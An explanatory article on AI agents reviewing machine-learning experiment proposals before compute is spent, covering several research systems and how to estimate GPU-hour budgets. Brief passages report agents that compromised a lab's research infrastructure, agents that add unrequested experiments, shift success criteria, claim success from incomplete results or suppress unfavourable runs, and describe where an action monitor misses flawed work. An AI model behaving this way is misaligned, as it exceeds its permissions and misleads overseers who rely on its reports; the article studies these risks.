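# Automated review of AI experiment proposals before compute is spent

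## What is reviewed before an experiment runs, and why

In automated experiment review, an AI system checks the plan for a machine-learning experiment before the experiment receives any computing time. Most of these experiments involve training a model in a new way and measuring the result. Training needs specialised processors, which are expensive and usually in demand, so research groups have long used budgets, queues and talks with senior colleagues to decide which experiments go ahead. A research agent is an AI system, normally built on a large language model, that can take up a question, write the code, start the training run and interpret the measurements with little human help. Research agents strain the existing arrangements because they can write plans faster than people can read them, and some groups now use a second agent to review the plans before the experiments run.

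### From idea to result

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's research agents into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and datasets, running the training and evaluation, analysing the results, and communicating them.

An agent that carries out every stage of an experiment first reads papers, earlier results or a researcher's request, then settles on a question and drafts a design. It edits code, tests it at small scale, and submits the full job to a cluster (a shared pool of processors). It watches the run for faults and compares the outcome with a baseline, the unmodified system that the new one has to beat. Its write-up is often the starting point for another experiment.

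The phases before the run cost money. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at the prices outside developers pay. Still, a group loses little by discarding a draft plan, but it can't recover the processor time of a training run that tested the wrong thing. The decision to spend compute (processing capacity) therefore falls between building and running. The boundary blurs a little in practice because an agent may already have done a pilot run, a small, low-compute version of the experiment that tests the plan, but review matters most when the agent asks for the full budget.

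### The proposal and the agents around it

Suppose that an agent wants to test a new loss function on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The loss function is the formula that scores the model's errors during training, and training adjusts the parameters to bring that score down. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. The agent's idea is to put extra weight on the words that the model finds hard. It writes this down:

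| Part of the proposal | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Research question | Does extra weight on hard words give a better model from the same text? |
| Change to test | Replace the standard loss with the weighted one and leave everything else alone |
| Starting code | The group's current training code for its 1-billion-parameter model, at a named version |
| Evaluation | Share of correct answers on one fixed set of test questions, with three runs for each loss |
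| Resources | Six runs of 100 GPU-hours each, 600 GPU-hours in all |

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. The three runs for each loss differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a training run's randomness, so the agent can see how much the results vary by chance.

The document under review is called a proposal. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same sense for a system of agents that improve commercial recommendation models, but its definition leaves out the resources. The proposer writes the proposal, and is an agent here but may be a person elsewhere. The auditor is the agent that reviews the proposal. It can approve the proposal, return it for revision, reject it, or escalate it, which means passing the decision to a person.

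Both agents run inside the harness, ordinary software that enforces permissions, budgets and launch conditions. The auditor is a language model whose judgement may be wrong or swayed by persuasive text, while the harness applies fixed rules. If the auditor approves 600 GPU-hours and the submitted job requests 6,000, the harness can block the launch regardless of how the auditor rated the idea.

### Four questions

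The auditor must determine whether the cost estimate is correct and affordable, whether someone is already doing the same work, what could go wrong and what prevents it, and whether the experiment can answer its question.

The cost estimate may be wrong. If a run needs 150 GPU-hours and the agent asked for 100, the job stops with two-thirds of the training done and no finished model to compare. Even if the estimate is correct, the experiment competes with other uses of the same processors. At OpenAI in August 2026, for example, new security restrictions on the Astra model took effect, and the processors allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2 per cent in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Compute that one experiment gives up rarely sits idle, so the 600 GPU-hours for the loss function are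 taken from another experiment, and rejecting a weak proposal frees them for a better one.

The auditor also checks whether someone may already have the answer, since agents that read the same papers are likely to have the same idea in the same week. It searches the experiment registry, a shared record of planned, running and finished experiments with their code, settings and results. A match doesn't necessarily lead to refusal. If the registry holds three comparable baseline runs of the same code, the agent can reuse them and reduce its request to 300 GPU-hours. If another agent tried the same loss on a model a third of the size, the larger test may be the sensible next step.

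The auditor looks for a specific safeguard against each hazard, from the tedious to the serious, and does not accept a proposer's assurance that it will be careful. An untested loss function can make training unstable, so that the model's errors shoot up overnight while the processors keep running. A rule that stops the run when the error passes a set level limits the waste. The job might overwrite a colleague's saved models, which a separate storage folder prevents. Agents also sometimes do things that nobody asked for. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

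The remaining question is whether the experiment is sound, meaning that it can test its hypothesis and support the intended conclusion, whatever the result. Suppose the agent had planned to compare the two models by their final training losses. The runs would finish without error, but each loss would come from a different formula, so comparing them would not show which model was better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models can spot such flaws, describes this judgement as a "pre-computation check". An auditor can settle much of the cost and overlap from arithmetic and records, but to judge soundness it has to reason about a result that does not exist yet.

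### Two ways for the auditor to be wrong

| | Auditor approves | Auditor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound proposal** | Correct approval: a useful test goes ahead | False rejection: a useful test never happens |
| **Flawed proposal** | False approval: the group pays for a test that cannot answer its question | Correct rejection: the compute goes elsewhere |

Ho and colleagues call a false approval a false positive and a false rejection a false negative. They count only soundness flaws, but the same table works for the other three questions, with a duplicate or badly costed proposal in the lower row.

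The false-approval rate is the share of flawed proposals that the auditor approves. A group paying for compute probably cares more about the share of approved proposals that are flawed, which also depends on how many of the submitted proposals are flawed. Suppose an auditor approves half of flawed proposals and 90% of sound ones. If 30 out of 100 proposals are flawed, it approves 15 flawed and 63 sound ones, so roughly one in five approved experiments is a waste. If 60 out of 100 are flawed, it approves 30 flawed and 36 sound ones, so nearly half of the approved experiments are a waste, even though the false-approval rate is still 50%.

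The two errors also leave different amounts of evidence, so groups will probably notice an auditor that is too lenient sooner than one that is too strict. If the auditor wrongly approves the loss-function test, the run uses 600 GPU-hours and may put a misleading result in the registry, where other agents could build on it. But the run also leaves code and measurements that somebody can examine later. If the auditor wrongly rejects the test, it leaves almost no evidence, and no one will learn whether the loss function works unless another proposer tries it.

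Returning a proposal for revision or escalating it to a human reviewer reduces the risk of both approving a flawed proposal and rejecting a sound one, but it takes more time. An auditor that escalated everything would never approve a flawed proposal, but people would still have to read every one.

### Neighbouring kinds of review

An auditor sees only the plan for an experiment but can still change it. A peer reviewer of a finished paper also sees the results, which can expose a bug through an implausible number or justify a weak-looking design through a large, consistent effect, but the compute has already been spent. Registered reports in ordinary science work similarly to an audit, in that a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect their data. Ho and colleagues built their test from conference submissions, whose reviewers had read the full papers, so they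 also asked machine-learning researchers to judge some of the proposals without seeing any results.

In AI, "audit" also refers to examining a trained model's behaviour. Testers probe the model for problems such as deception or a willingness to help with crimes, and judge it by what it does. The auditor of a proposal reads a document before the new model exists, so its approval doesn't show whether that model will behave well. The proposal for the 1-billion-parameter model with the new loss might pass review, and the model might still need a behavioural audit before anyone used it.

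### The volume of agent-run research

Agents have become good at the mechanical side of experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives a model the code and data from a published paper and requires it to replicate the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But every task starts from an experiment that someone else had already judged worth doing.

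AI laboratories report that the amount of work done by their agents has grown quickly. OpenAI reports that before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That month, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and notes that its available compute also grew, so the increase cannot be credited to agents alone. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still judged which ideas to pursue, and each had more experiments to judge.

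Anthropic published comparable figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On this scale, "led" means that Claude did most of a task from start to finish on a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time.

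Anthropic also uses an automated monitor to check every action of those agents before execution, usually within seconds. Raj reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. Unlike proposal review, this monitoring inspects single actions. In the version of the loss-function experiment that compares training losses, every command would be harmless, so a monitor looking for dangerous actions would have no reason to stop any of them.

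Outsiders can check little of this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could check more than most. It interviewed Anthropic employees and received internal data from the company over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the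 evaluators found most informative. Outsiders also can't tell from a rate of improvement, even an accurate one, how many experiments went into it or how many were worth running.

Human reading time is the more tangible limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The article cites Amdahl's law, which it uses to mean that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Proposals can pile up in the same way, even in much smaller operations. The system that Yang and colleagues describe completed 636 experiments in about 25 days, or some 25 a day. At an hour of careful reading per proposal, reviewing them would take three people working full time, not counting the drafts that never became experiments.

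## How a proposal passes from draft to launch

The 636 experiments came from AgentX-Model, whose recommendation models predict how people will respond to items such as videos and advertisements. Yang and colleagues write that people set the goals and constraints and control which models reach users, but individual experiments don't need a person's approval. An agent reviews every proposal and must approve it before the experiment can start.

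### Drafting the proposal

AgentX-Model divides the work between a Research Agent, which decides what to investigate, and a Model Agent, which writes the code, trains the model and returns the measurements. The Research Agent contains both the proposer, which Yang and colleagues call the Assembler, and the Auditor.

Scheduling rules written by people determine the type of task. A Reproduce task tries a published method on the group's own model, and a Follow-up continues an earlier experiment. A Composition combines changes from different experiments. A Diagnose task gathers evidence about a fault before anyone commits to a repair. The Assembler then reads papers, code and earlier results to look for a concrete experiment of the assigned type. If the evidence doesn't support one, it defers, which means it delivers nothing and waits for the next scheduling opportunity.

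The proposal is a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

*P* = (*q*, *s*, *δ*, *ν*)

Here *q* is the research question, *s* is the starting implementation (the exact code that the experiment will change), *δ* is the modification, and *ν* is the evaluation, including the reference results and success criteria. In the loss-function experiment, *s* would be the named version of the training code and *δ* would be the switch to the weighted loss. The tuple does not include the GPU-hours requested. The harness controls budgets separately through fixed rules, so this Auditor judges only the design.

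Each part of the proposal has to be specific enough to rule out a different experiment. If *δ* replaces a component, the proposal names both the new operation and the old path to remove. Otherwise the Model Agent might add the new component beside the old one and measure the two together. The proposal also specifies the starting code separately from the comparison baseline, because a repair may start from a diagnostic model and still have to preserve the accuracy of an earlier, better one.

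### Review and revision

The Auditor reads the proposal in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the Assembler's reasoning, so it is less likely to accept a step merely because it has already followed the argument that led there. But both roles run on the same language model, GLM-5.2, so the Auditor is still prone to that model's mistakes.

The two roles share a description of the baseline model that covers its inputs, prediction tasks and structure, with references to the supporting code. If a checked description of that version of the baseline already exists, they reuse it. Otherwise, they inspect the code to produce one. This lets them disagree about the experiment without also disagreeing about the model, but an error in the shared description could mislead both.

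The Auditor mainly checks whether making the change *δ* to the code *s*, and evaluating it by *ν*, can answer *q*. It reviews the supporting evidence, the expected observations and the open assumptions. For a Diagnose task, it identifies which observation could contradict the proposed explanation. For a Composition, it identifies what each source contributes beyond the changes they share.

If the Auditor objects, the Assembler addresses the most important issue and resubmits. It keeps the established facts about the baseline and reads further only if the revision involves new code or there is conflicting evidence. Yang and colleagues separated revision from exploration because an agent could reopen a broad investigation in response to a small review comment. After the Assembler resubmits, the Auditor checks whether the revision resolves the issue. A proposal may need several passes. This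 happened with a Composition that mistakenly repeated a component of one of its sources.

A proposal that remains unsupported doesn't go forward. The Research Agent can try an alternative it recorded earlier, or defer. The harness also halts an attempt that runs out of time, uses up its revisions or stops making progress. The time limit stops an agent that keeps reading without choosing a candidate, a problem seen during development. The revision limit restricts how often a proposer can resubmit a flawed idea in the hope of a more favourable review.

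### Two checks on one version

A proposal goes to the Model Agent only if the Auditor approves it and automated checks confirm that it contains the required information, that its source references exist and that the model versions match. The checks can catch errors a language model could overlook, such as a wrong version number in a long document, but they can't tell whether a reference is relevant. The Auditor has to notice when a cited line of code exists but has nothing to do with the proposed change.

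Approval applies only to the exact version that the Auditor reviewed, and any later edit requires another review. Suppose the Auditor approves the loss-function experiment with three runs for each loss, and the proposer then cuts this to one run each to save compute. The edit might change only a single digit, but the experiment could no longer show how much the results vary by chance. A harness can enforce the rule with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. The harness stores the hash at approval and blocks the launch of any proposal that doesn't match it.

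The starting code needs the same treatment. In AgentX-Model, the business baseline can change as better models arrive, so a proposal written for last month's baseline may describe a component that no longer exists.

### A draft that aimed at the wrong output

One proposal passed the automated checks and would still have tested the wrong thing. It concerned calibration, the agreement between how often a model predicts a response and how often people actually respond. AgentX-Model measures this with a ratio that Yang and colleagues abbreviate as PCOC:

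PCOC = total predicted responses ÷ total observed responses

A value above 1 means the model predicts too many responses, and a value below 1 means it predicts too few. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Pure guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model can rank items well and still be badly calibrated.

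After the agents adapted a published method that routes each prediction task to selected parts of a shared network, AUC apparently rose from 0.7737 to 0.7789, but the business side then identified a bias in the predictions. The Research Agent set up a Diagnose experiment that increased the weight on the calibration part of the loss tenfold. The model's learned correction hardly moved, and PCOC on the test data was 0.954. The Model Agent inferred that the correction had settled and advised against increasing the weight again. The next step was a Follow-up that would calculate a correction factor directly from the training data by dividing the observed total by the predicted total.

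The Assembler's first draft applied this idea to a different prediction output from the one with the reported bias. The Auditor found the mismatch by comparing the draft with the Diagnose experiment's report and code. It also found that the draft cited the original baseline code without establishing the modified model as the starting point. The Assembler rewrote the question, the code instructions and the evaluation. The delivered proposal named the correct output, kept the parent experiment's modifications, and required calibration measurements before and after the correction and a check that the model still ranked well. The proposal went through one blocking review and one resubmission, and was delivered about 20 minutes after the first request for review.

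The first draft could have produced a plausible measurement for an output that had drawn no complaints, and the mistake might have been hard to see in the results. The revised experiment's first run collapsed during training, with an AUC of 0.5. The Model Agent reran the same code twice, and in those runs the correction reduced the calibration error by 22.8 and 22.7 per cent.

AUC stayed above the business baseline in both healthy runs, but by less than 0.002. Repeated runs of one implementation in the same setting, with the seed fixed, had a standard deviation of about 0.0022, so the ranking gain may be noise. In the offline tests, the model also predicted too few responses, whereas the original complaint was that it predicted too many in live use. The Auditor had made the experiment relevant to the fault, but that didn't guarantee a repair. Yang and colleagues also chose which two cases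 to describe, so readers can't estimate from them how often the Auditor catches such errors.

### From approval to training

Once a proposal is approved, the Model Agent writes an implementation plan. Software checks that the plan has the required elements, and a language model checks that it is faithful to the research materials. After coding, the implementation goes through a smoke test, a short run that shows whether the code works at all, and an independent comparison with the plan. The harness then checks the evidence for that comparison, including whether the cited code exists. If the Model Agent uses up its allowed repairs, the harness records a failure and the round ends before training.

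One proposal can lead to several rounds of coding and training, and the Model Agent may revise the model between rounds as long as it stays within the approved scope. Version binding therefore locks the question and the experimental design, but it can't lock every line of code that runs. The computing platform supplies the evaluation code, however, and the Model Agent can't change it.

### What the production figures measure

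In a ten-day sample, AgentX-Model made 886 attempts to produce a proposal and delivered 262 to the Model Agent. The Research Agent may defer before it has anything to submit, and a single attempt may include several reviews, so this 30 per cent delivery rate is not the share of reviewed drafts that were approved.

Yang and colleagues followed 200 of the delivered proposals more closely. The median time to produce one, including investigation, review and revision, was 33.6 minutes, and nine in ten took less than about 50 minutes. The Model Agent returned outputs for 198 of them, and 177 yielded verifiable measurements. The review loop is therefore fast enough for routine use, and most approved proposals can run, but these figures don't measure whether the proposals are sound.

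Of the 636 completed experiments, 560 (88 per cent) had a higher AUC than the business baseline. Much of that success came from the starting models, because many already beat the baseline and could still beat it after an experiment made them slightly worse. In the longest-running business setting, 302 of 308 Compositions beat the baseline, but in a separate archive from the same setting, only 6 of 139 beat the better of the models they combined. Follow-ups did better, with 46 of 91 beating their direct parent, but only 7 of 77 beat every comparable ancestor.

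Results also depended on the setting. Where the starting model was already heavily optimised, 19 of 47 experiments beat the baseline, and none of the seven that tried a method straight from a paper did so. An experiment counted as an improvement if its best round beat the baseline by more than one millionth. Since repeated runs varied by 0.001 to 0.002, some of the smaller gains are probably due to chance.

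None of this isolates the Auditor's effect. Yang and colleagues don't report what share of drafts it approved, or how reviewed experiments compared with ones that skipped review. An earlier version of the Research Agent followed steps prescribed by engineers, but it used the same Auditor, so comparing the two versions wouldn't show the effect of review. Their replay benchmark doesn't measure that effect either, because it compares ways of choosing the next experiment. A direct test would run a random sample of unreviewed first drafts alongside the versions that the Auditor approved. AgentX-Model already keeps its drafts, reviews and revisions, so the test would mainly require extra compute.

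### Other ways to arrange the review

Other research systems give the reviewer less authority or involve the reviewer at a different point. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated research system that takes AI projects from an idea to a finished paper without human intervention. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses scientific data in rounds, one hypothesis per round, and lets a scientist choose the direction between rounds. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues tested it in astronomy, economics and biology.

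Two systems from October 2026 are at opposite ends of the range in how much power they give reviewers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a coding agent finds its own research question and consults a critic that can only advise. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura et al., 2026), the agents in a quantum-physics laboratory can stop one another's work.

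| Review | What the reviewer can inspect | Whether the verdict binds |
|---|---|---|
| AgentX-Model, proposal | The proposal, facts about the baseline, and the code and reports of earlier experiments | Yes |
| FARS, proposal | The draft proposal | Only up to a limit on failed drafts |
| FARS, execution plan | The plan and the proposal it should follow | Yes |
| DiscoveryAgent, work in progress | The current round's report, and optionally the web | No |
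| Fujimura's system, candidate questions | Five questions with method outlines and closest prior work, and the web | No |
| Quantum laboratory, proposals and designs | Proposals, experimental designs and written reports | Yes |

### What a refusal can stop

FARS has an evaluation agent that can accept a research proposal, return it for revision or reject it. To keep the system from revising forever, a circuit breaker selects the best available draft after repeated failures and sends it on. AgentX-Model ends the attempt instead. The difference matters most for weak ideas, since they are likely to fail repeatedly. FARS may go on to use processor time on the least bad version of a weak idea that AgentX-Model would have dropped after some reading and writing.

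The later review in FARS is stricter. A planning agent breaks the accepted proposal into ordered experiments. For each one, an experiment agent checks the available software, models and data, then writes an execution plan. An independent reviewer compares this plan with the proposal and sends it back until it is satisfactory. The experiment agent then carries out the work with full tool permissions. Tang and colleagues introduced this separation because an agent left to itself may add experiments that nobody requested, change the success criteria or claim success from incomplete results.

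An execution plan can follow its proposal exactly and still describe a bad experiment. If the loss-function proposal said to compare the two final training losses, a reviewer checking only whether the plan matches the proposal should approve a plan that did so. Whether the experiment is sound has to be judged earlier, at the gate with the circuit breaker.

Human reviewers found design problems in the finished work. Tang and colleagues collected 282 reviews from volunteers, covering 140 of the 166 papers that FARS produced in its first public run. The mean rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. Nearly 93 per cent of the reviews criticised the experiments, most often for testing too narrowly, and 22.7 per cent described faults such as confounded comparisons or suppressed unfavourable runs. It is unclear from the reviews how many of these faults were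 visible in the proposals. FARS deliberately produces short papers, which explains some of the narrowness, and an agent can introduce a confounded comparison or leave out a bad run after both proposal reviews are over.

A binding refusal can create a lot of extra work for the proposers. In the quantum laboratory, one agent acts as principal investigator (PI), the scientist in charge of a study. Over about 30 hours it rejected 75 proposals, accepting none from the first 17 batches. Some repeated known results, and others contained logical errors, lacked significance or had no feasible test. A manager agent noticed that the proposers kept returning to the same few ideas and excluded them from later instructions. The PI eventually chose a revised version of a proposal it had rejected. Its selection instructions allowed it to choose nothing only if no candidate was novel, feasible or impactful.

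The PI also rejected the first experimental design for the chosen question, because ordinary interpolation could predict the results meant to test the new theory. The agents then designed another experiment in which the theory and interpolation gave different predictions. Before measurement, a separate safety agent also had to approve the design, checking it against limits people had configured for voltage, power and other settings.

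Advice can still change an experiment a good deal. In Fujimura's system, the critic raised 119 points over five runs, and the research agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. In one run, the agent planned to study changes in crop diversity using a classified map for both calibration and validation. After the critic objected, the agent used farmers' declarations instead, because errors in the map would have affected both steps. The critique cost about $2 per run.

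But the critic never changed which question the agent chose. The procedure made that unlikely because it barred the agent from basing its choice on the critic's rankings or suggestions of new topics. In another run, a reviewer of the finished draft found that the adjustment under test had little to correct, so its lack of effect was largely predictable. An advisory critic could improve the measurements in such a study but could not stop it from running. These experiments ran on a single laptop, and a poor question wasted a few hours of work. Letting the agent proceed without the critic's approval would be harder to justify for a job that occupied a cluster for a week. Fujimura also acknowledges that, without evaluations from before and after the critique, its effect on the quality of the papers is unknown.

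DiscoveryAgent's reviewer is also advisory, and it intervenes after work has begun. At a chosen interval, it reads the report built up so far in the round and comments on novelty, rigour and direction. A director agent, which assigns the analyses, takes these comments into account in its next request. Queen and colleagues leave the reviewer out of exploratory rounds, in which the director surveys a dataset without a fixed hypothesis, to avoid the overhead of criticism. This seems reasonable for analyses that need little compute, but observations from these rounds feed into later hypotheses and could carry unnoticed errors into them.

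### What the reviewer can see

DiscoveryAgent adapts its reviewer to the subject. At the start of each run, another agent writes the reviewer's instructions from the description of the data and the research task. A reviewer might focus on causal claims in an epidemiology project, or on novelty in a project seeking new mechanisms. The system saves the instructions so people can examine them later.

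Even with tailored instructions, the reviewer sees only what the report includes. The agent that runs DiscoveryAgent's code returns a short summary to the director, and the reviewer reads the report built from such summaries. In the biology study, the system treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which put every gene starting with "CD" into one family. This error compromised the round's conclusion, and only what Queen and colleagues call audit agents found it later. These agents inspect completed work and can search its code and records.

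They also ran a small study in which human reviewers looked for errors deliberately inserted into the work. Reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.50 errors each, against 0.25 for those who had only the paper and the code. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the fuller record and how much from having an agent to search it. Still, the result fits the calibration case in AgentX-Model, where the Auditor found the wrong output by opening the parent experiment's report and code. The mistake would have been much harder to see from the text of the proposal alone.

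Some information is better kept from the reviewer. Fujimura's critic receives the five candidate questions without the research agent's scores or preferred choice, so it can't simply endorse the agent's favourite. It is also a different model from the research agent, unlike the Auditor in AgentX-Model. In the quantum laboratory, the agent that judges whether the equipment can perform an experiment receives the theory and the equipment's full specification, but not the discussion that led to the theory.

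The PI in that laboratory was less independent of the work it judged. It began a new conversation for each batch of proposals, but after choosing one, it stayed in the same conversation to develop the theory and design the tests. It was then judging experiments on a result it had derived itself. It did reject a design that would have made its theory look good too easily, which is encouraging, but Mansouri and colleagues describe only one investigation. The PI also could not examine the raw photon counts, which stayed on the instrument computer, so it judged the measurements from reports written by the agent that had made them.

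## Checking the compute budget

An auditor can independently estimate how much compute a proposal needs from the model size, the amount of training data, the hardware and the number of runs, all of which the proposal should state. The auditor should make this estimate before looking at the requested figure, just as Fujimura's critic judges the candidate questions without seeing the research agent's scores.

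### From the design to GPU-hours

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, or 2 FLOP per parameter. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. This gives a common rule of thumb:

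Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The speed of the processor converts this into time:

GPU-hours per run = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The peak is the processor's rated maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100 per cent because processors spend time waiting for data and for one another. The whole experiment then costs:

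Total GPU-hours = GPU-hours per run × arms × seeds × expected reruns

An arm is one of the versions being compared. The last factor is the average number of attempts per finished run, which is 1 if no attempts fail.

Suppose the agent with the new loss function now wants three arms (the standard loss, a mild weighting and a strong one) with five seeds each. The model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens. The processors have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40 per cent utilisation.

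| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per run | 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Time per run | 1.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) | About 83 GPU-hours |
| Number of runs | 3 arms × 5 seeds | 15 |
| Total, if nothing fails | 15 runs at 83.3 GPU-hours | About 1,250 GPU-hours |

The proposer has asked for 250, which covers only three runs, so the auditor can tell that the proposer counted one seed per arm instead of the five promised. If the harness had accepted 250 as the budget, the compute might have run out after three runs of the standard loss, with nothing to compare them with. The auditor returns the proposal, and the proposer can either request the full amount or cut the design. The budget has to cover every seed the proposal promises, and whether a comparison needs five is a separate question of method.

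If one run in ten fails, each finished run takes 1.11 attempts on average. The total then rises to about 1,390 GPU-hours if every failure comes at the very end of a run, or about 1,320 if failures come halfway through on average.

Utilisation is the easiest number to get wrong. At 30 per cent instead of 40, the same 15 runs take about 1,670 GPU-hours rather than 1,250. The auditor can check the experiment registry for the utilisation that similar jobs achieved. It should also check the peak throughput figure, because manufacturers quote several, depending on the number format, and a proposer who picks the wrong one can easily halve the estimated GPU-hours.

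### Where the formula fails

The rule of thumb omits most of the computation in attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the ones before it. In training, attention adds roughly 12 × layers × width × context length FLOP per token. The width is the number of values that represent each token, and the context length is the number of tokens the model processes at once. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, this adds about 13 per cent to the rule's estimate at a context length of 2,000. At 32,000, each token takes two to three times as much compute as the rule predicts, depending on how well the software avoids unnecessary comparisons.

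In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, receives a score for each and trains on the results. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, but the model produces the tokens of an answer one after another, which uses little of the processor's capacity. If training runs at 40 per cent utilisation and generation at 5 per cent, generating an answer takes more than two and a half times as long as training on it, even though it needs only a third of the arithmetic. Answers may also get longer as the model learns, so nobody knows the number of tokens in advance.

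These runs can also be long and fragile. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that supervises reinforcement learning while it runs. One training run in the paper lasted 14.7 days and had 11 runtime failures, about one every 32 hours. The agents repaired each fault and resumed from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the run had restarted from the beginning after every failure, it would have had little chance of finishing.

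Evaluation can use more compute than training if the model under test works as an agent. An agent rereads its accumulated history at every step, so the token count climbs quickly, and the agent may take different steps each time it attempts the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models four times each on 500 software-repair problems. On the same problem, a model's longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human ratings of difficulty did little to predict token use. About 7 per cent of the problems that experts thought would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

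The auditor also has to count how often the evaluation runs. If the proposer tests all 15 models from the loss-function experiment at ten points during training, the budget has to cover 150 evaluations.

### Correcting the estimate with a pilot run

Some doubts about a proposal can be resolved without a GPU. In AutoRL, agents that propose a change to a training run can first test it on CPUs, for example by applying a new scoring rule to stored answers and seeing whether it corrects past mistakes. In one run, 131 initial ideas led to 20 changes in the actual training. Before considering how much compute a larger test would need, an auditor can ask whether the proposer has done such checks.

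A pilot run then replaces the assumptions about speed with a measurement. The proposer trains each arm for a few minutes on the real hardware, at the full model size and context length, and records how many tokens it processes per second. The estimate of 83 GPU-hours assumes about 67,000 tokens per second on each processor. If the pilot reaches only 50,000, the true utilisation is 30 per cent, and the auditor has learned from one or two GPU-hours of testing that the budget is more than 400 GPU-hours short. The pilot should also save a checkpoint and run the evaluation once, because both take time that the formula doesn't include.

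Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, show how far off a calculation can be without measurements. They estimated how long small language and vision models take to process one batch of data from the amount of arithmetic, the memory traffic and the processors' rated speeds. On 42 test runs, the estimates were 56 per cent too low on average. They then used 106 measured runs to fit a statistical correction, which cut the average error from 22.8 to 2.75 milliseconds. A statistical model that predicted the time directly from the same information was off by 11.9 milliseconds, so correcting the calculation worked better than replacing it. Fixed delays probably matter more in jobs this short than in a training run of several days, but correcting a calculation with measured runs should work for both.

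They timed text generation on a single processor and restarted the program three times for each setting. Timings within one launch typically varied by 0.27 per cent, but the averages of separate launches varied by 3.2 per cent, and by up to 20 per cent in a few settings. Two short pilots from separate launches may therefore be more informative than one pilot twice as long.

A pilot can't show how long a model's answers will be after a week of reinforcement learning, or how often a machine will fail. When the compute estimate depends on such unknowns, a group can release the budget in stages and, before each stage, compare the compute used so far with the estimate. In AutoRL, human researchers keep control of the budget for later stages.

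### Asking a language model for the estimate

An auditor could guess the run time from a description of the job instead of calculating it. Molakalapalli and colleagues tested this with three language models and compared them with simple statistical methods. Some training jobs used custom scripts, and others used the Hugging Face Trainer, a standard training library. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true run time.

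| Predictor | Custom scripts | Hugging Face Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 27.4 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five examples | 38.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, five examples | 372.1 | 38.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five examples | 329.8 | 64.4 |
| Linear regression on earlier runs | 30.9 | 27.6 |
| The median of earlier runs, every time | 149.8 | 50.5 |

With no examples, Claude was about as accurate on the custom scripts as a regression on 465 earlier runs, and 93 per cent of its predictions were within a factor of two. The other two models did worse than a predictor that gave the same answer for every job. Five examples of measured run times halved Claude's error on the library jobs but increased it on the custom scripts, and Molakalapalli and colleagues could not explain the increase.

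An estimate with a 27 per cent error is accurate enough to show that a proposer left out a factor of five, but not to set a time limit. All the jobs ran on single processors in one university cluster. Claude's average error on the custom scripts was 157 seconds, which suggests that most of them were short. It is unknown how well Claude would predict a run that takes several days on hundreds of processors.

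Language models are worse at predicting their own consumption, which matters when the proposer asks for an inference budget as well as GPU-hours. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect a software problem and estimate how many tokens it would need to solve it. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best, and every model tended to underestimate. Two of the older models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

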